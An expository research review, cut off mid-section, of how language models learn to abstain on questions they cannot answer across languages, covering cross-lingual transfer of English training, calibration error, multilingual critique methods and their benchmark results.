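The sum of the two scores is a rough test of whether a model declines unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones. Suppose a model declines the same percentage *d* of questions whether or not the passage contains the answer. It scores *d* on the unanswerable questions and at most 100 − *d* on the answerable ones, where declining earns nothing. Its two scores can't add up to more than 100, so a model with a higher sum must decline unanswerable questions more often. A sum below 100 is less informative, because wrong answers also lower it.

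AYA-101 passes easily, with a sum of 178 in English and between 157 and 169 in the other languages, so its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart mostly carried over. Aya-23 scores 158 in English but only 97 in Thai, 83 in Hindi, 98 in Chinese and 99 in Arabic. In Thai it declined 93% of the unanswerable questions, but its scores don't suggest that it declined the answerable ones any less often.

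mT5-large falls in between, with sums from 113 in Arabic to 148 in Spanish. Its score on unanswerable questions hardly varies with the language, while its score on answerable ones drops from 83 in English to 30 in Arabic. If it often declines because it can't follow the passage, then an easier passage should make it answer more questions of both kinds. With English passages and questions in the other languages, its average on answerable questions rises from 50.6 to 71.0 and its average on unanswerable ones falls from 82.2 to 74.2, as this explanation predicts. AYA-101 changes by less than three points on either.

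Aya-23 was poor at finding answers in Thai passages even before the English training. When Gorodissky and colleagues prompted it with a few English examples, it scored 16.9 on the answerable questions and declined only 7.8% of the unanswerable ones. The training didn't help it find answers, but it made the model more likely to decline when it couldn't find them. Under miXQuAD's labels, declining an answerable question is a failure. But if a model should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong, many of those replies were right. A reader is better off with "no answer" than with a false one, although the reply is misleading if it suggests that the passage lacks the information.

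AYA-101 did worse on MLQA-IDK, which uses different passages and a different method of making unanswerable questions. With questions in English, it averaged 62.1 on answerable questions and 81.0 on unanswerable ones. Chinese passages were the hardest, at 40.8 and 84.0. Excessive abstention isn't the only cause of the low score on answerable questions in Chinese, because AYA-101 scored about the same on them before training (42.6), when it declined far fewer of the unanswerable ones (45.6%).

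The results for low-resource languages are more worrying. Gorodissky and colleagues also tested AYA-101 on XTREME-UP, which pairs questions in other languages with English paragraphs. Averaged over 26 low-resource languages of India, English training raised the model's score on unanswerable questions from 85.5 to 88.5 but cut its score on answerable ones from 62.0 to 45.5, so the model would have been more useful in those languages without the training. The shift to a new dataset probably explains part of the loss, because the answerable score also fell in Arabic and Russian, by 11 and 14 points.

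### How much of the gain is learning the format

Training can also raise scores in a new language just by showing the model what kind of reply the task requires, without transferring any skill. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) reports evidence of this from seven models fine-tuned on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects and tested in six other languages. If the models had learned something about Arabic that helps with related languages, scores should have risen more in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese than in French, Japanese and Korean.

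GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy rose by 33.5 percentage points, from 45.3% to 78.8%, with gains of 33 points in French and 32 in Korean. Once the researchers accounted for starting accuracy, the related languages gained about 8 points less than the others. Models that already did well gained little. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, went from 88.2% to 90.5%.

The researchers then let the original GPT-OSS-120B reason step by step before choosing an option, and it reached 86.3% without any extra training. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model could already read these languages, and that both training and reasoning helped it express what it understood in the required format. Each language had only 100 test questions, and none involved abstention. But a similar process could occur when a model learns from English examples that it may decline to answer.

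The prompting experiments by Gorodissky and colleagues allow a rough check. They gave models that had not been fine-tuned three English examples, one of them unanswerable. AYA-101 then declined 35.2% of the unanswerable English questions in miXQuAD. Adding an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer raised this to 54.7% and lowered its score on answerable questions by only about one point. Fine-tuning increased the rate from 35.2% to 86.8%, and the instruction alone achieved 38% of that gain. The same instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 5.0% to 60.2%.

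Another prompt asked only whether the passage had enough information to answer the question. With this prompt, AYA-101 before fine-tuning recognized 85% of the unanswerable questions, averaged over both language settings, about as many as after fine-tuning. It also wrongly rejected 29% of the answerable ones, whereas the fine-tuned model, judging by its F1 scores, rejected at most about 23%. So AYA-101 could already recognize most unanswerable questions, including those in other languages, before it was trained to do so in English. The training mainly got it to use this ability while answering, and perhaps made it a little more accurate.

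### A gap in a text and a gap in memory

None of this shows that a model would also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. A model can tell that a passage doesn't say which growth hormone was approved last by comparing the question with the passage, without knowing anything about growth hormones. A question about a poet's birthplace comes with no passage, so the model must judge whether it can recall the answer, and what it can recall can differ between languages.

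Gorodissky and colleagues also removed the passages from the questions that the test labels as answerable, and AYA-101's average score fell from 73.2 to 2.6. The model therefore fails nearly all of these questions without the passages, and should have declined them. They ran this check with ordinary prompts on models they had not fine-tuned, so it doesn't show whether English training on passages would have led the model to decline.

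Weakness in a language may cause opposite mistakes when a model answers from a passage and when it answers from memory. A model that reads Thai badly may find nothing in a Thai passage that matches the question, which looks much like the answer being missing, so it will probably abstain too often. When the same model fails to recall a fact in Thai, it has no failed search to notice and can still produce a plausible name, so it will probably answer too often. If this is right, an experiment with passages could make English training look safer in low-resource languages than it would be for questions from memory.

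Training on passages can also damage the signal a model would need to judge its own answers. Gorodissky and colleagues measured uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, with more negative values meaning more confidence. Before fine-tuning, AYA-101 averaged −0.900 when it was right and −0.829 when it was wrong. After fine-tuning, the averages were −0.865 and −0.875, so it was slightly more confident when wrong. Although it had become much better at recognizing when an answer was missing, a threshold on this measure would no longer have separated its correct answers from its mistakes.

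### Confidence after training in English

A single confidence threshold for abstaining works across languages only if a given level of confidence means the same thing in each. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* with two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. They fine-tuned both in English on four tasks, including XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and then measured the expected calibration error in other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R's error was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. mBERT's error reached 45.2% in Thai. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task had about the same error in English as in the other languages.

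Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found the same in question answering. They fine-tuned five models, the largest being LLaMA-2-7B, on an English dataset in which every passage contains the answer. Averaged over the five models, the calibration error was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in eleven other languages, ranging from 14.0% in Spanish to 21.3% in Hindi. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 33% to 56%, but the calibration error grew proportionally more. A model that learns a task in English may therefore be able to do it in another language but be less well calibrated there.

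Both studies examined how calibration error correlates with the amount of text the model had seen in each language and with how closely the language's grammar resembles that of English. For XLM-R on XNLI, Ahuja and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 with the amount of text (on a logarithmic scale) and −0.88 with grammatical similarity, so the error was larger for languages with less text and for those less like English. On a product-review task, both correlations were weaker, at about −0.4 to −0.5. Yang and colleagues found correlations between 0.56 and 0.77 with grammatical distance from English, and between −0.31 and −0.72 with the share of training text. Each correlation is based on at most fifteen languages. Languages that resemble English also tend to have more text, so the correlations can't show which of the two matters.

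#### Remedies with and without other languages

Some of this error is easy to remove. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. Developers pick the *T* that best fits a set of questions with known answers. If two options have raw scores of 2 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, when *T* = 1, and e/(e + 1), or 0.73, when *T* = 2. The choice of option stays the same. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence during training by setting the target for the correct option slightly below 100% and splitting the remainder among the other options.

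Ahuja and colleagues compared these methods with and without examples from the target language. The table shows the average calibration error, in percent, in languages other than English. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event.

| Remedy | Uses target-language examples | XLM-R, XNLI | mBERT, XNLI | XLM-R, XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
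| Temperature scaling on English data | No | 6.7 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Label smoothing | No | 6.9 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Both | No | 4.9 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Label smoothing, and temperature scaling on target-language data | Yes | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Label smoothing, and fine-tuning on target-language examples | Yes | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

English data alone removed at least half of the error in most cases, and examples in the target language reduced it further. There were at most 2,500 of these examples per language, and only 100 for XCOPA, where fine-tuning on so few lowered accuracy.

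Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on English questions, with and without machine translations into other languages. After training on 9,929 English questions, mBERT had an average calibration error of 17.8%. Training on six times as many English questions reduced the error to 12.2%. Training on the same larger number of questions, machine-translated to cover English and five other languages, reduced it to 5.6%, and calibration also improved in languages outside those six. The benefit was much smaller for mT5, whose error fell from 24.1% to 21.0%. The extra English data helped most in English, where it reduced mBERT's error from 9.9% to 3.7%, while the translated mix left it at about 10%.

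#### Larger and newer models

Larger models are also less well calibrated in other languages than in English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an average calibration error for LLaMA3 of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. General instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on data in high-resource languages and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

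In the most extreme case Huang and colleagues report, tuning raised the calibration error of Gemma-2-2B from 5.1% to 31.7% over all 42 languages and improved accuracy by less than five points. Tuning with label smoothing gave almost the same accuracy with an error of 4.4%. The error of Llama-3.1-8B rose less, from 2.3% to 7.1%.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a probability for each option in a list, such as tools for handling a request. Applications accept the top option if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise abstain or pass the case on. The researchers fine-tuned three recent base models on 24,000 examples, either in English only or in several languages, and compared them with untuned versions. They measured added overconfidence as the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence when the same questions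 appear in another language.

English training didn't increase this overconfidence. Averaged over 13 languages, it fell from 3.0 to 2.1 points for Gemma 4 and from 2.5 to 0.9 for Qwen3.8, although differences below one point may be noise. Training in 13 other languages as well as English reduced it to 1.1 points for Gemma 4 and 1.0 for Qwen3.8. These results may differ from the instruction-tuning results because Du and colleagues trained the models on the same kind of decision they tested. Label smoothing, which had helped in the other studies, slightly increased Gemma 4's overconfidence here.

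Some skills also carried over well. Qwen3.8's accuracy on mathematics in Tamil rose from 55.7% to 84.3% when the training included mathematics in English but none in Tamil. Its accuracy at deciding when to call a tool rose from 70.7% to 91.3%. That decision is closer to abstention than mathematics is, because the model has to judge whether to act. But the test for it is mostly machine-translated, and Du and colleagues found that models did better on a language model's translations than on human ones in all 23 comparisons. English training could also do harm. When it included examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a query, Tamil accuracy on that task fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

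In the same study, Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for 25 published models, choosing the lowest at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. The models accepted 85% of their English answers. In Tamil they accepted 80%, and only 90.0% of those were right, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. Confidence fell less than accuracy, and the gap was especially large on knowledge questions, which are the closest to the questions a model can't answer and should abstain from. Over all 13 languages, accuracy on knowledge questions fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. The models' training data isn't public, so these figures show how a threshold set in English performs in other languages, rather than the effect of training only in English.

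Setting a new confidence threshold for each language largely restores the accuracy. With 50 labelled questions per language, 93.7% of accepted answers were right, and with 500, 94.9% were. However, the models then answer fewer questions. Getting back to 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the models' answers, because their confidence also ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably in Tamil. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 85.3% of the time in Tamil, compared with 89.5% for the same questions in English.

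## Abstention methods compared across languages, and feedback in related languages

Besides fine-tuning a model to abstain, a developer can set a threshold on its confidence, ask it to check its own answer, or compare several of its answers. Researchers designed and tested most of these methods in English. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng and colleagues present what they describe as the first study of abstention in many languages, and propose a new method in which the model criticizes its own answer in several related languages. They tested Aya-13B, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. These models are now old, so the comparisons between methods are more useful today than the scores. Later researchers have retested some of those comparisons.

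### English methods in 26 other languages

The questions came from two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Another team had machine-translated both from English into 26 languages. Feng and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of typical training text. Eight are high-resource, including German, Chinese and Vietnamese. The seven low-resource languages are all South Asian: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. English is in neither group, so the averages don't show how much worse a method does in other languages than in English.

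They tried nine existing methods. Two set a threshold on the probability of the model's answer, and these probabilities weren't available for GPT-4, so the table shows GPT-4's results with the other seven. The scores are abstain accuracy, the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or is right to decline, with high-resource languages first and low-resource languages second.

| Method | When the model abstains | MMLU | HellaSwag |
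|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | It gives a probability below a threshold | 43.2% / 48.7% | 53.6% / 37.6% |
| Instruction tuning | It has learned to say that it lacks the knowledge | 78.9% / 47.3% | 65.6% / 33.0% |
| Self-reflection | It judges its own answer to be false | 68.6% / 58.9% | 65.8% / 44.9% |
| More information | It says it needs more information | 69.4% / 61.9% | 38.6% / 51.5% |
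| Back-translation | It abstains on the English translation | 76.4% / 62.1% | 53.8% / 57.6% |
| Self-consistency | Its answers vary too much over repeated attempts | 73.5% / 59.1% | 75.9% / 56.6% |
| Conflict | It drops its answer when shown a case for another | 73.0% / 58.9% | 63.9% / 55.0% |

Most methods did worse in the low-resource languages. Feng and colleagues report average drops of 35.3% for instruction tuning, 33.3% for self-reflection and 12.2% for self-consistency. The first figure must be relative to the starting score, because no drop in the table exceeds 33 points. Five of the fourteen low-resource scores are also below 50%. In those cases, GPT-4 would have scored higher by making the same decision every time. Always answering scores the model's accuracy and always abstaining scores 100% minus that, so one of the two always reaches at least 50%.

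With Aya-13B on MMLU, the stated-confidence method scored 61.3% in high-resource languages and 48.6% in low-resource ones, where the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. Some other methods did not show this drop. The conflict method, for example, scored 56.4% in both groups of languages with the same model and benchmark.

The back-translation method is closest to the hypothetical model that copies its English decisions. The question is translated into English, the model decides from the translation whether to abstain, and that decision is applied to the answer in the original language. With GPT-4, deciding in English this way worked better in low-resource languages, such as Bengali and Tamil, than any of the other six methods on both datasets. On MMLU, it still scored higher in high-resource languages (76.4%) than in low-resource ones (62.1%), as one would expect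 if GPT-4's knowledge in languages like German is closer to its knowledge in English. With Aya-13B, the method did poorly, scoring 39.0% in low-resource languages on MMLU.

### What the instruction-tuning result says about transfer

Instruction tuning is the only one of the nine methods that trains the model itself to abstain. Its 35.3% drop would be direct evidence that English training fails to transfer only if the training questions were in English. Feng and colleagues don't say what language the questions were in, and refer readers to their earlier study for details of the method.

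In that study, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng and colleagues used only English. They built the training data much as in R-Tuning, using a held-out part of each dataset and replacing the model's wrong answers with an apology for not knowing. They then tested the tuned model on the test set from the same dataset. When they changed the dataset or the model between training and testing, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%, even though the language stayed the same.

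The multilingual study set aside 200 questions in each language for validation. If the model was tuned on the Bengali ones, its Bengali score shows how well a small amount of Bengali training works and does not measure transfer. If it was tuned on English questions, the score measures transfer, but a drop could come from lower accuracy in Bengali rather than worse decisions about when to abstain.

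Another set of scores gives a hint. For Aya-13B on MMLU, Feng and colleagues also report reliable accuracy, which is the share of the given answers that are right, and effective reliability (right answers minus wrong ones, over all questions). These are related by

effective reliability = coverage × (2 × reliable accuracy − 1)

so coverage can be worked out from them. For the tuned model in low-resource languages, reliable accuracy is 34.8% and effective reliability −25.4%, which gives a coverage of about 83%. The tuned model thus answered most questions and got about two thirds of its answers wrong.

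Training on Bengali questions would probably have made the model abstain too often, because Aya-13B gets most of them wrong and most of the training targets would have been apologies. The low abstention rate is easier to explain if the training was in English and the habit of abstaining didn't carry over, or if the tuning was weak. This is a guess from one model's averages, so the 35.3% drop shouldn't count as evidence for or against transfer.

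### How far decisions agree between languages

If a model declines the same questions in every language, a developer could decide whether to decline each question once, in English, and reuse that decision in other languages. Feng and colleagues tested whether the decisions match by applying their own feedback method to the same questions in groups of three languages. The percentages appear to be shares of the questions that the model declined in at least one of the three languages.

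| Group of three languages | Declined in at least two |
|---|---|
| Related to each other | 74.5% |
| Unrelated | 48.1% |
| High-resource | 70.5% |
| Low-resource | 48.4% |

They conclude that decisions carry over only partly, mainly between languages that are closely related and well represented in the training data. But this kind of overlap also rises when a model abstains more often. If a model declines half of the questions in each of three languages, choosing them independently, then 57% of the questions it declines in at least one language will be declined in at least two. If it declines 65% of the questions, the figure is 75%. Without the abstention rates, we can't tell how much of the 74.5% is real agreement.

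Feng and colleagues also report the share of questions on which the model abstains in all three languages or in none. By this measure, the gap between related and unrelated languages nearly disappears (23.1% against 20.9%), but the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages remains (32.1% against 16.2%). These figures are surprisingly low. If a model abstained on the same share *q* of questions in each language, and decided independently each time, its three decisions would agree on *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³ of the questions, which is never less than 25%. Three of the four groups fall below 25%, so either the model abstained much more in some languages than in others, or its decisions had very little in common.

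However, the right decision can differ between languages, so disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake. The overlap figures only compare the decisions with each other, not with whether the model could answer correctly, so they can't be used to separate these cases from errors.

### Asking for critiques in related languages

Feng and colleagues' own method starts from the idea that a model may notice an error in one language that it misses in another. For a Bengali question, it works as follows:

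1. The model answers the question.
2. An English prompt asks it to review the answer and write a paragraph of feedback in Hindi. The same prompt then asks for feedback in Telugu and in Nepali.
3. The model reads the question, the answer and the three critiques, and says whether the answer is true or false. If it says "false", the system abstains.

Despite the word "teaching" in the paper's title, the method doesn't change the model's weights. The model learns nothing from one question to the next, and no labelled examples are needed. The method therefore can't show whether English training transfers, only whether an unchanged model has information about its own errors that a different procedure would bring out.

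One example is a Chinese question about whom a non-profit's activity report is mainly for. The model chose the beneficiaries, but the correct answer was those who provide its resources. The Arabic critique was that informing beneficiaries wasn't the only purpose, and it mentioned donors. The Slovak critique was similar. The model then rejected its answer. In another example, about how scientists know the structure of the Earth's interior, the model proposed samples from deep drilling. The Arabic critique was in favour of drilling, the Slovak one was barely coherent, and the Danish one was in favour of measuring the magnetic field. None mentioned seismic waves, the correct answer, but the model still abstained. Critiques can evidently help without being right, perhaps because confused critiques are a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

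Feng and colleagues tested whether the choice of languages matters by comparing four versions, with the three critiques in the language of the question, in English, in random languages, or in related languages. The table shows abstain accuracy for each version.

| Language of the critiques | GPT-4, MMLU, high-resource | GPT-4, MMLU, low-resource | GPT-4, HellaSwag, low-resource | Aya-13B, MMLU, low-resource | Aya-13B, HellaSwag, low-resource |
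|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 72.8% | 61.3% | 47.8% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| English | 78.9% | 61.7% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 52.7% |
| Random | 69.8% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| Related | 78.5% | 67.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 57.7% |

Feedback in related languages did best in all four low-resource comparisons. For questions in high-resource languages, English feedback worked just as well with GPT-4. The paper's reported gain of up to 9.2% over existing methods is relative. It comes from GPT-4's MMLU score, which rose from 62.1% with back-translation to 67.8%, a gain of 5.7 points. On HellaSwag, the gain over back-translation was under two points.

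### Why several languages might help

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the critiques into English and classify how the three critiques of each answer related to one another. Critiques in a single language were much more often near-copies, while critiques in random languages were more often unrelated. Critiques in related languages contradicted one another more often than the others did, and abstain accuracy was highest when they did. So the benefit may come from disagreement, as in self-consistency, and changing the language may help by producing varied but relevant opinions.

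A test with ChatGPT supports this. When the critiques in the three languages were translations of one another, abstain accuracy on MMLU fell from 44.3% to 37.3% in low-resource languages and from 58.6% to 44.9% in mid-resource languages. It therefore matters that the model writes a new critique in each language. Replacing the related languages with the most distant ones lowered the low-resource score less, to 41.8%.

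With Aya-13B and critiques in randomly chosen languages, abstain accuracy in low-resource languages rose from 46.9% with one critique to 49.6% with two and 58.3% with three, then fell to 50.0% with four or five. Feng and colleagues say performance saturates at three, but a method that gathers independent opinions shouldn't lose eight points when a fourth is added. When they reran the related-language version three times, its low-resource average varied by only about one point. Decisions on single questions were less stable. With more randomness in the critiques, three runs gave the same decision on between 71% and 84% of MMLU questions, depending on the language.

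#### Compared with never answering

The extra scores for Aya-13B imply that a system that always abstained would have a higher abstain accuracy on MMLU in the low-resource languages than any of the methods. Aya-13B with self-reflection answered almost every question, and 33.6% of those answers were right. Its accuracy without abstention is therefore about 34%, so a system that never answered would have an abstain accuracy of about 66%. The best method, feedback in related languages, reached 63.5%.

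The feedback still had some value, because Aya-13B's remaining answers were more accurate than its average. With the feedback, it answered about 27% of the questions and got 44.7% of those right. But it gave more wrong answers than right ones, and it declined roughly 63% of the questions it could have answered correctly. In high-resource languages, where Aya-13B got about 40% right, a model that never answered would score about 60%, slightly below the 63.1% with feedback in related languages.

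### Choosing the languages

To decide which languages are related, Feng and colleagues used lang2vec, a database that describes each language with lists of numbers (vectors) for six attributes, such as syntax, geography and ancestry. They define the distance between two languages ℓ and ℓ′ as

dist(ℓ, ℓ′) = (1/|*A*|) Σₐ (**v**ₐ(ℓ) · **v**ₐ(ℓ′)) / (‖**v**ₐ(ℓ)‖ ‖**v**ₐ(ℓ′)‖)

where *A* is the set of attributes and **v**ₐ(ℓ) is the vector for attribute *a*. They then select the three languages with the smallest distance. But the expression inside the sum is cosine similarity, which is largest when two vectors point the same way. Taken literally, the formula would choose the three least similar languages.

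The published lists suggest that this is a mistake in the formula, not in the experiment. They pair Spanish with Catalan, Romanian and French, and Tamil with Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada. The choices for Chinese (Arabic, Slovak and Danish) and Arabic (Chinese, Slovak and Danish) are stranger, and may be due to missing data. When Feng and colleagues selected by geography alone, both languages got English, Russian and German. These are the first three languages in the study's list, as would happen if all the distances were tied. For Chinese at least, feedback in "related" languages was close to feedback in randomly chosen ones.

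They also tried other ways of choosing, using ChatGPT on MMLU. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every language has the same score.

| How the languages were chosen | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six attributes | 64.1% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 0.094 |
| Syntax only | 64.5% | 58.4% | 44.0% | 0.097 |
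| Geography only | 65.9% | 58.9% | 47.1% | 0.088 |
| Sound system only | 65.0% | 58.8% | 50.2% | 0.069 |
| Proposed by the model | 63.2% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 0.098 |
| Culture | 64.3% | 62.0% | 53.2% | 0.044 |

The culture option relied on clusters from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Feng and colleagues conclude that culture is a driving factor in multilingual abstention. A simpler explanation is that the culture option may have helped by choosing languages ChatGPT knows better. It assigned Arabic, Hindi and Bengali to the South Asian languages, and ChatGPT had seen far more Arabic and Hindi than Kannada or Malayalam, which the default option often chose. The sound-system option, which came second, gave Tamil critiques in Chinese, Italian and Dutch, which ChatGPT writes well but which are not culturally close to Tamil. Feng and colleagues did not compare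 culturally close languages with distant ones that have similar amounts of training text, so they can't separate the two explanations.

The amount of training text in a language can't fully explain the results either, since English critiques did poorly with GPT-4 on questions in low-resource languages, possibly because three critiques in English were too alike. Critiques may work best in several languages that the model writes well, whether or not they are related to the language of the question.

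#### Critiques from a second model

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the questions and Aya-13B write the critiques. In low-resource languages on MMLU, abstain accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.5%. It improved in six of the seven languages, most of all in Telugu (63.6% to 73.5%). In high-resource languages, Aya-13B's critiques made the results worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small multilingual model could supervise a stronger general one.

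Part of the gain may come from using feedback from a second model, regardless of its languages. In an earlier English study, Feng and colleagues found that replacing a model's own critiques with critiques from other models raised abstain accuracy on MMLU from 56.4% to 71.2% for Mistral-7B and from 55.0% to 67.6% for LLaMA2-70B, but lowered it from 72.6% to 66.0% for ChatGPT. Showing that Aya-13B's languages contributed to the gain would require comparing it with a model of similar strength trained mostly on English.

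#### Translated questions

All of these scores come from questions written for English speakers. Feng and colleagues found the widest gaps between high-resource and low-resource languages in subjects such as US history, European history and US foreign policy, and the narrowest in subjects such as physics, electrical engineering and logical fallacies. A translated exam contains many questions about the United States and few about Bengal, so it will rarely include facts that a model knows better in Bengali than in English. This favours methods that rely on English, including back-translation. Machine translation can also distort a question or its answer options, so a wrong answer may result from a translation error rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

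### Judging each critique separately

A critique can also mislead. In one example from *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the model correctly answered a Chinese question about collective security, but one of three critiques in Chinese rejected the answer. Their method is meant for deciding when to trust critiques. It asks the model three times, without any critique, whether its answer is true, then generates three critiques in each related language and asks for a verdict after each. If the critiques change the verdicts enough, the method takes a majority vote of the verdicts that followed critiques. Otherwise, it uses the verdicts given without them.

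Sun and colleagues measure the change with two causal effects. They first convert each set of verdicts into a probability *p* that the answer is true. Three "true" verdicts give *p* = 0.73, two give 0.58, one gives 0.42 and none gives 0.27. Both effects are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how different two distributions are. The direct effect is the divergence between *p* without critiques and 0.5, and the feedback effect is the divergence between *p* without critiques and *p* with them. The method uses the critiques if the feedback effect is larger.

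In one of the paper's examples, about complex numbers, two of the three verdicts without critiques were "true", giving a direct effect of 0.0034. With critiques, only one was "true", giving a feedback effect of 0.0137. Because the feedback effect was larger, the method followed the critiques and correctly abstained.

As described, however, this comparison can never change the outcome. If the verdicts with and without critiques have opposite majorities, the two values of *p* lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The gap between them, which is the feedback effect, is then larger than the gap between 0.5 and the value without critiques, so the method uses the verdicts with critiques. If the majorities are the same, both sets of verdicts give the same decision. Either way, the decision is the majority of the verdicts that followed critiques. The same holds for several languages, because the method can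 reject the critiques only when the majority after critiques in every language matches the majority without them.

The published results partly support this. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that always follows the critiques. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, its scores were identical to the full method's in six of eight languages. With Aya-13B on MMLU, the scores differed (52.2% against 54.5% for the full method), so the program may not match the description exactly, or the two versions may have used different samples.

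The method mainly adds to the original a separate verdict on each critique and a vote over nine verdicts. The table shows its results on MMLU, averaged over four high-resource or mid-resource languages and four low-resource ones. The last column gives the best of four simpler methods: stated confidence, self-reflection, more information and conflict.

| Model | Three critiques, one verdict | Nine critiques, nine verdicts | Best simpler method |
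|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 73.8% | 68.6% |
| ChatGPT | 52.1% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Aya-13B | 55.0% | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 51.2% |
| Phi-4 | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53.1% |

Feng and colleagues' method clearly beat the simpler methods only with GPT-4o. With ChatGPT, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, it did worse than the best simpler method. Weaker models may have trouble weighing three conflicting critiques at once, which would explain why separate verdicts helped Llama 3.2 most.

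The nine-verdict version also had an advantage because Sun and colleagues used 100 held-out questions to help pick the related languages for each question language. By their count, it takes ten requests to the model per question, compared with five for the original method and two for self-reflection. Even GPT-4o did ten points worse in the low-resource languages, at 68.7% against 78.8%.

The advantage of related languages was also smaller in these tests. On HellaSwag, Sun and colleagues applied their method with different critique languages:

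| Model | Same as the question | English | Random | Related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 72.3% | 72.2% | 75.4% |
| ChatGPT | 50.8% | 58.8% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| Aya-13B | 56.4% | 57.7% | 57.0% | 61.2% |

GPT-4o did almost as well with critiques in the question's language as with critiques in related languages. But on the same dataset, GPT-4 scored 11 points lower in low-resource languages with critiques in the question's language than with critiques in related ones. Related-language critiques, such as Hindi critiques for a Bengali question, may help less when a model writes the question's language better.

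### Asking or translating the question again

*MKA* (2025), short for Multilingual Knowledge Abstention, changes the language of the question instead of the critique. It translates the question into several related languages, gets an answer in each, and decides whether to abstain based on how much the answers agree. The project's write-up reports a 15.5% improvement even for English. It is reproduced in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study comparing machine-generated and human research ideas.

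Abstaining may also be the wrong remedy if the model misread the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models that write out their reasoning, usually in English, before they reply. When the researchers placed a correct English translation of the question at the start of that reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0% on school-level mathematics. On science questions, which also require knowledge, it rose from 53.6% to 73.5%, close to the 77.0% the model scored in English without the translation.

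Kang and colleagues then trained detectors to recognize when the model had misunderstood a question, and added a translation only in those cases. Translating about 20% of the mathematics questions raised average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, and translating every question raised it to 89.4%. Abstain accuracy does not reflect the benefit of this kind of repair. Qwen3-4B would have scored 100% on that measure if it had declined every Swahili question it would otherwise have gotten wrong. It would also have left about 70% of the questions unanswered, although it could have solved most of those with a translation.

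Back-translation in Feng and colleagues' comparison misses the same opportunity. It uses English to decide whether to abstain but keeps the answer from the original language, so the decision may not fit that answer. If the system also answered in English and translated the reply, the decision would at least apply to the answer it gives.

But English can also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, gave Qwen3-4B questions in the original language, in English translation, or in both. In Urdu and Yoruba, the results were as follows:

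| Language of the text | Reading comprehension: accuracy | Calibration error | Knowledge exam: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 9.4% | 28.6% | 12.8% |
| English | 85.4% | 6.5% | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Both | 81.7% | 9.3% | 44.6% | 17.6% |

With a passage to read, English text improved both accuracy and calibration, except that Llama-3.1-8B gained no accuracy in these two languages. On the knowledge exam, where the model had to rely on what it remembered, either form of English help raised accuracy but increased the calibration error by about five points. Mitra and Agrawal therefore add English only when the model's calibrated confidence signals suggest that its first answer is unreliable. A developer who adds translations to a system that abstains below a confidence threshold would have to set that threshold again.

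## Whether the internal signal of not knowing is shared across languages

Training in English could improve abstention in every language at once if a model's activations contain the same signal in every language when it can't answer a question. (Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text.) English training would then only have to link this signal to the reply "I don't know". Researchers look for such a signal with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of a question or answer from the activations.

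### How researchers test a probe across languages

To train a probe in English and test it in Khmer, for example, researchers take these steps:

1. They label a set of English questions, for instance by whether the premise is true or false.
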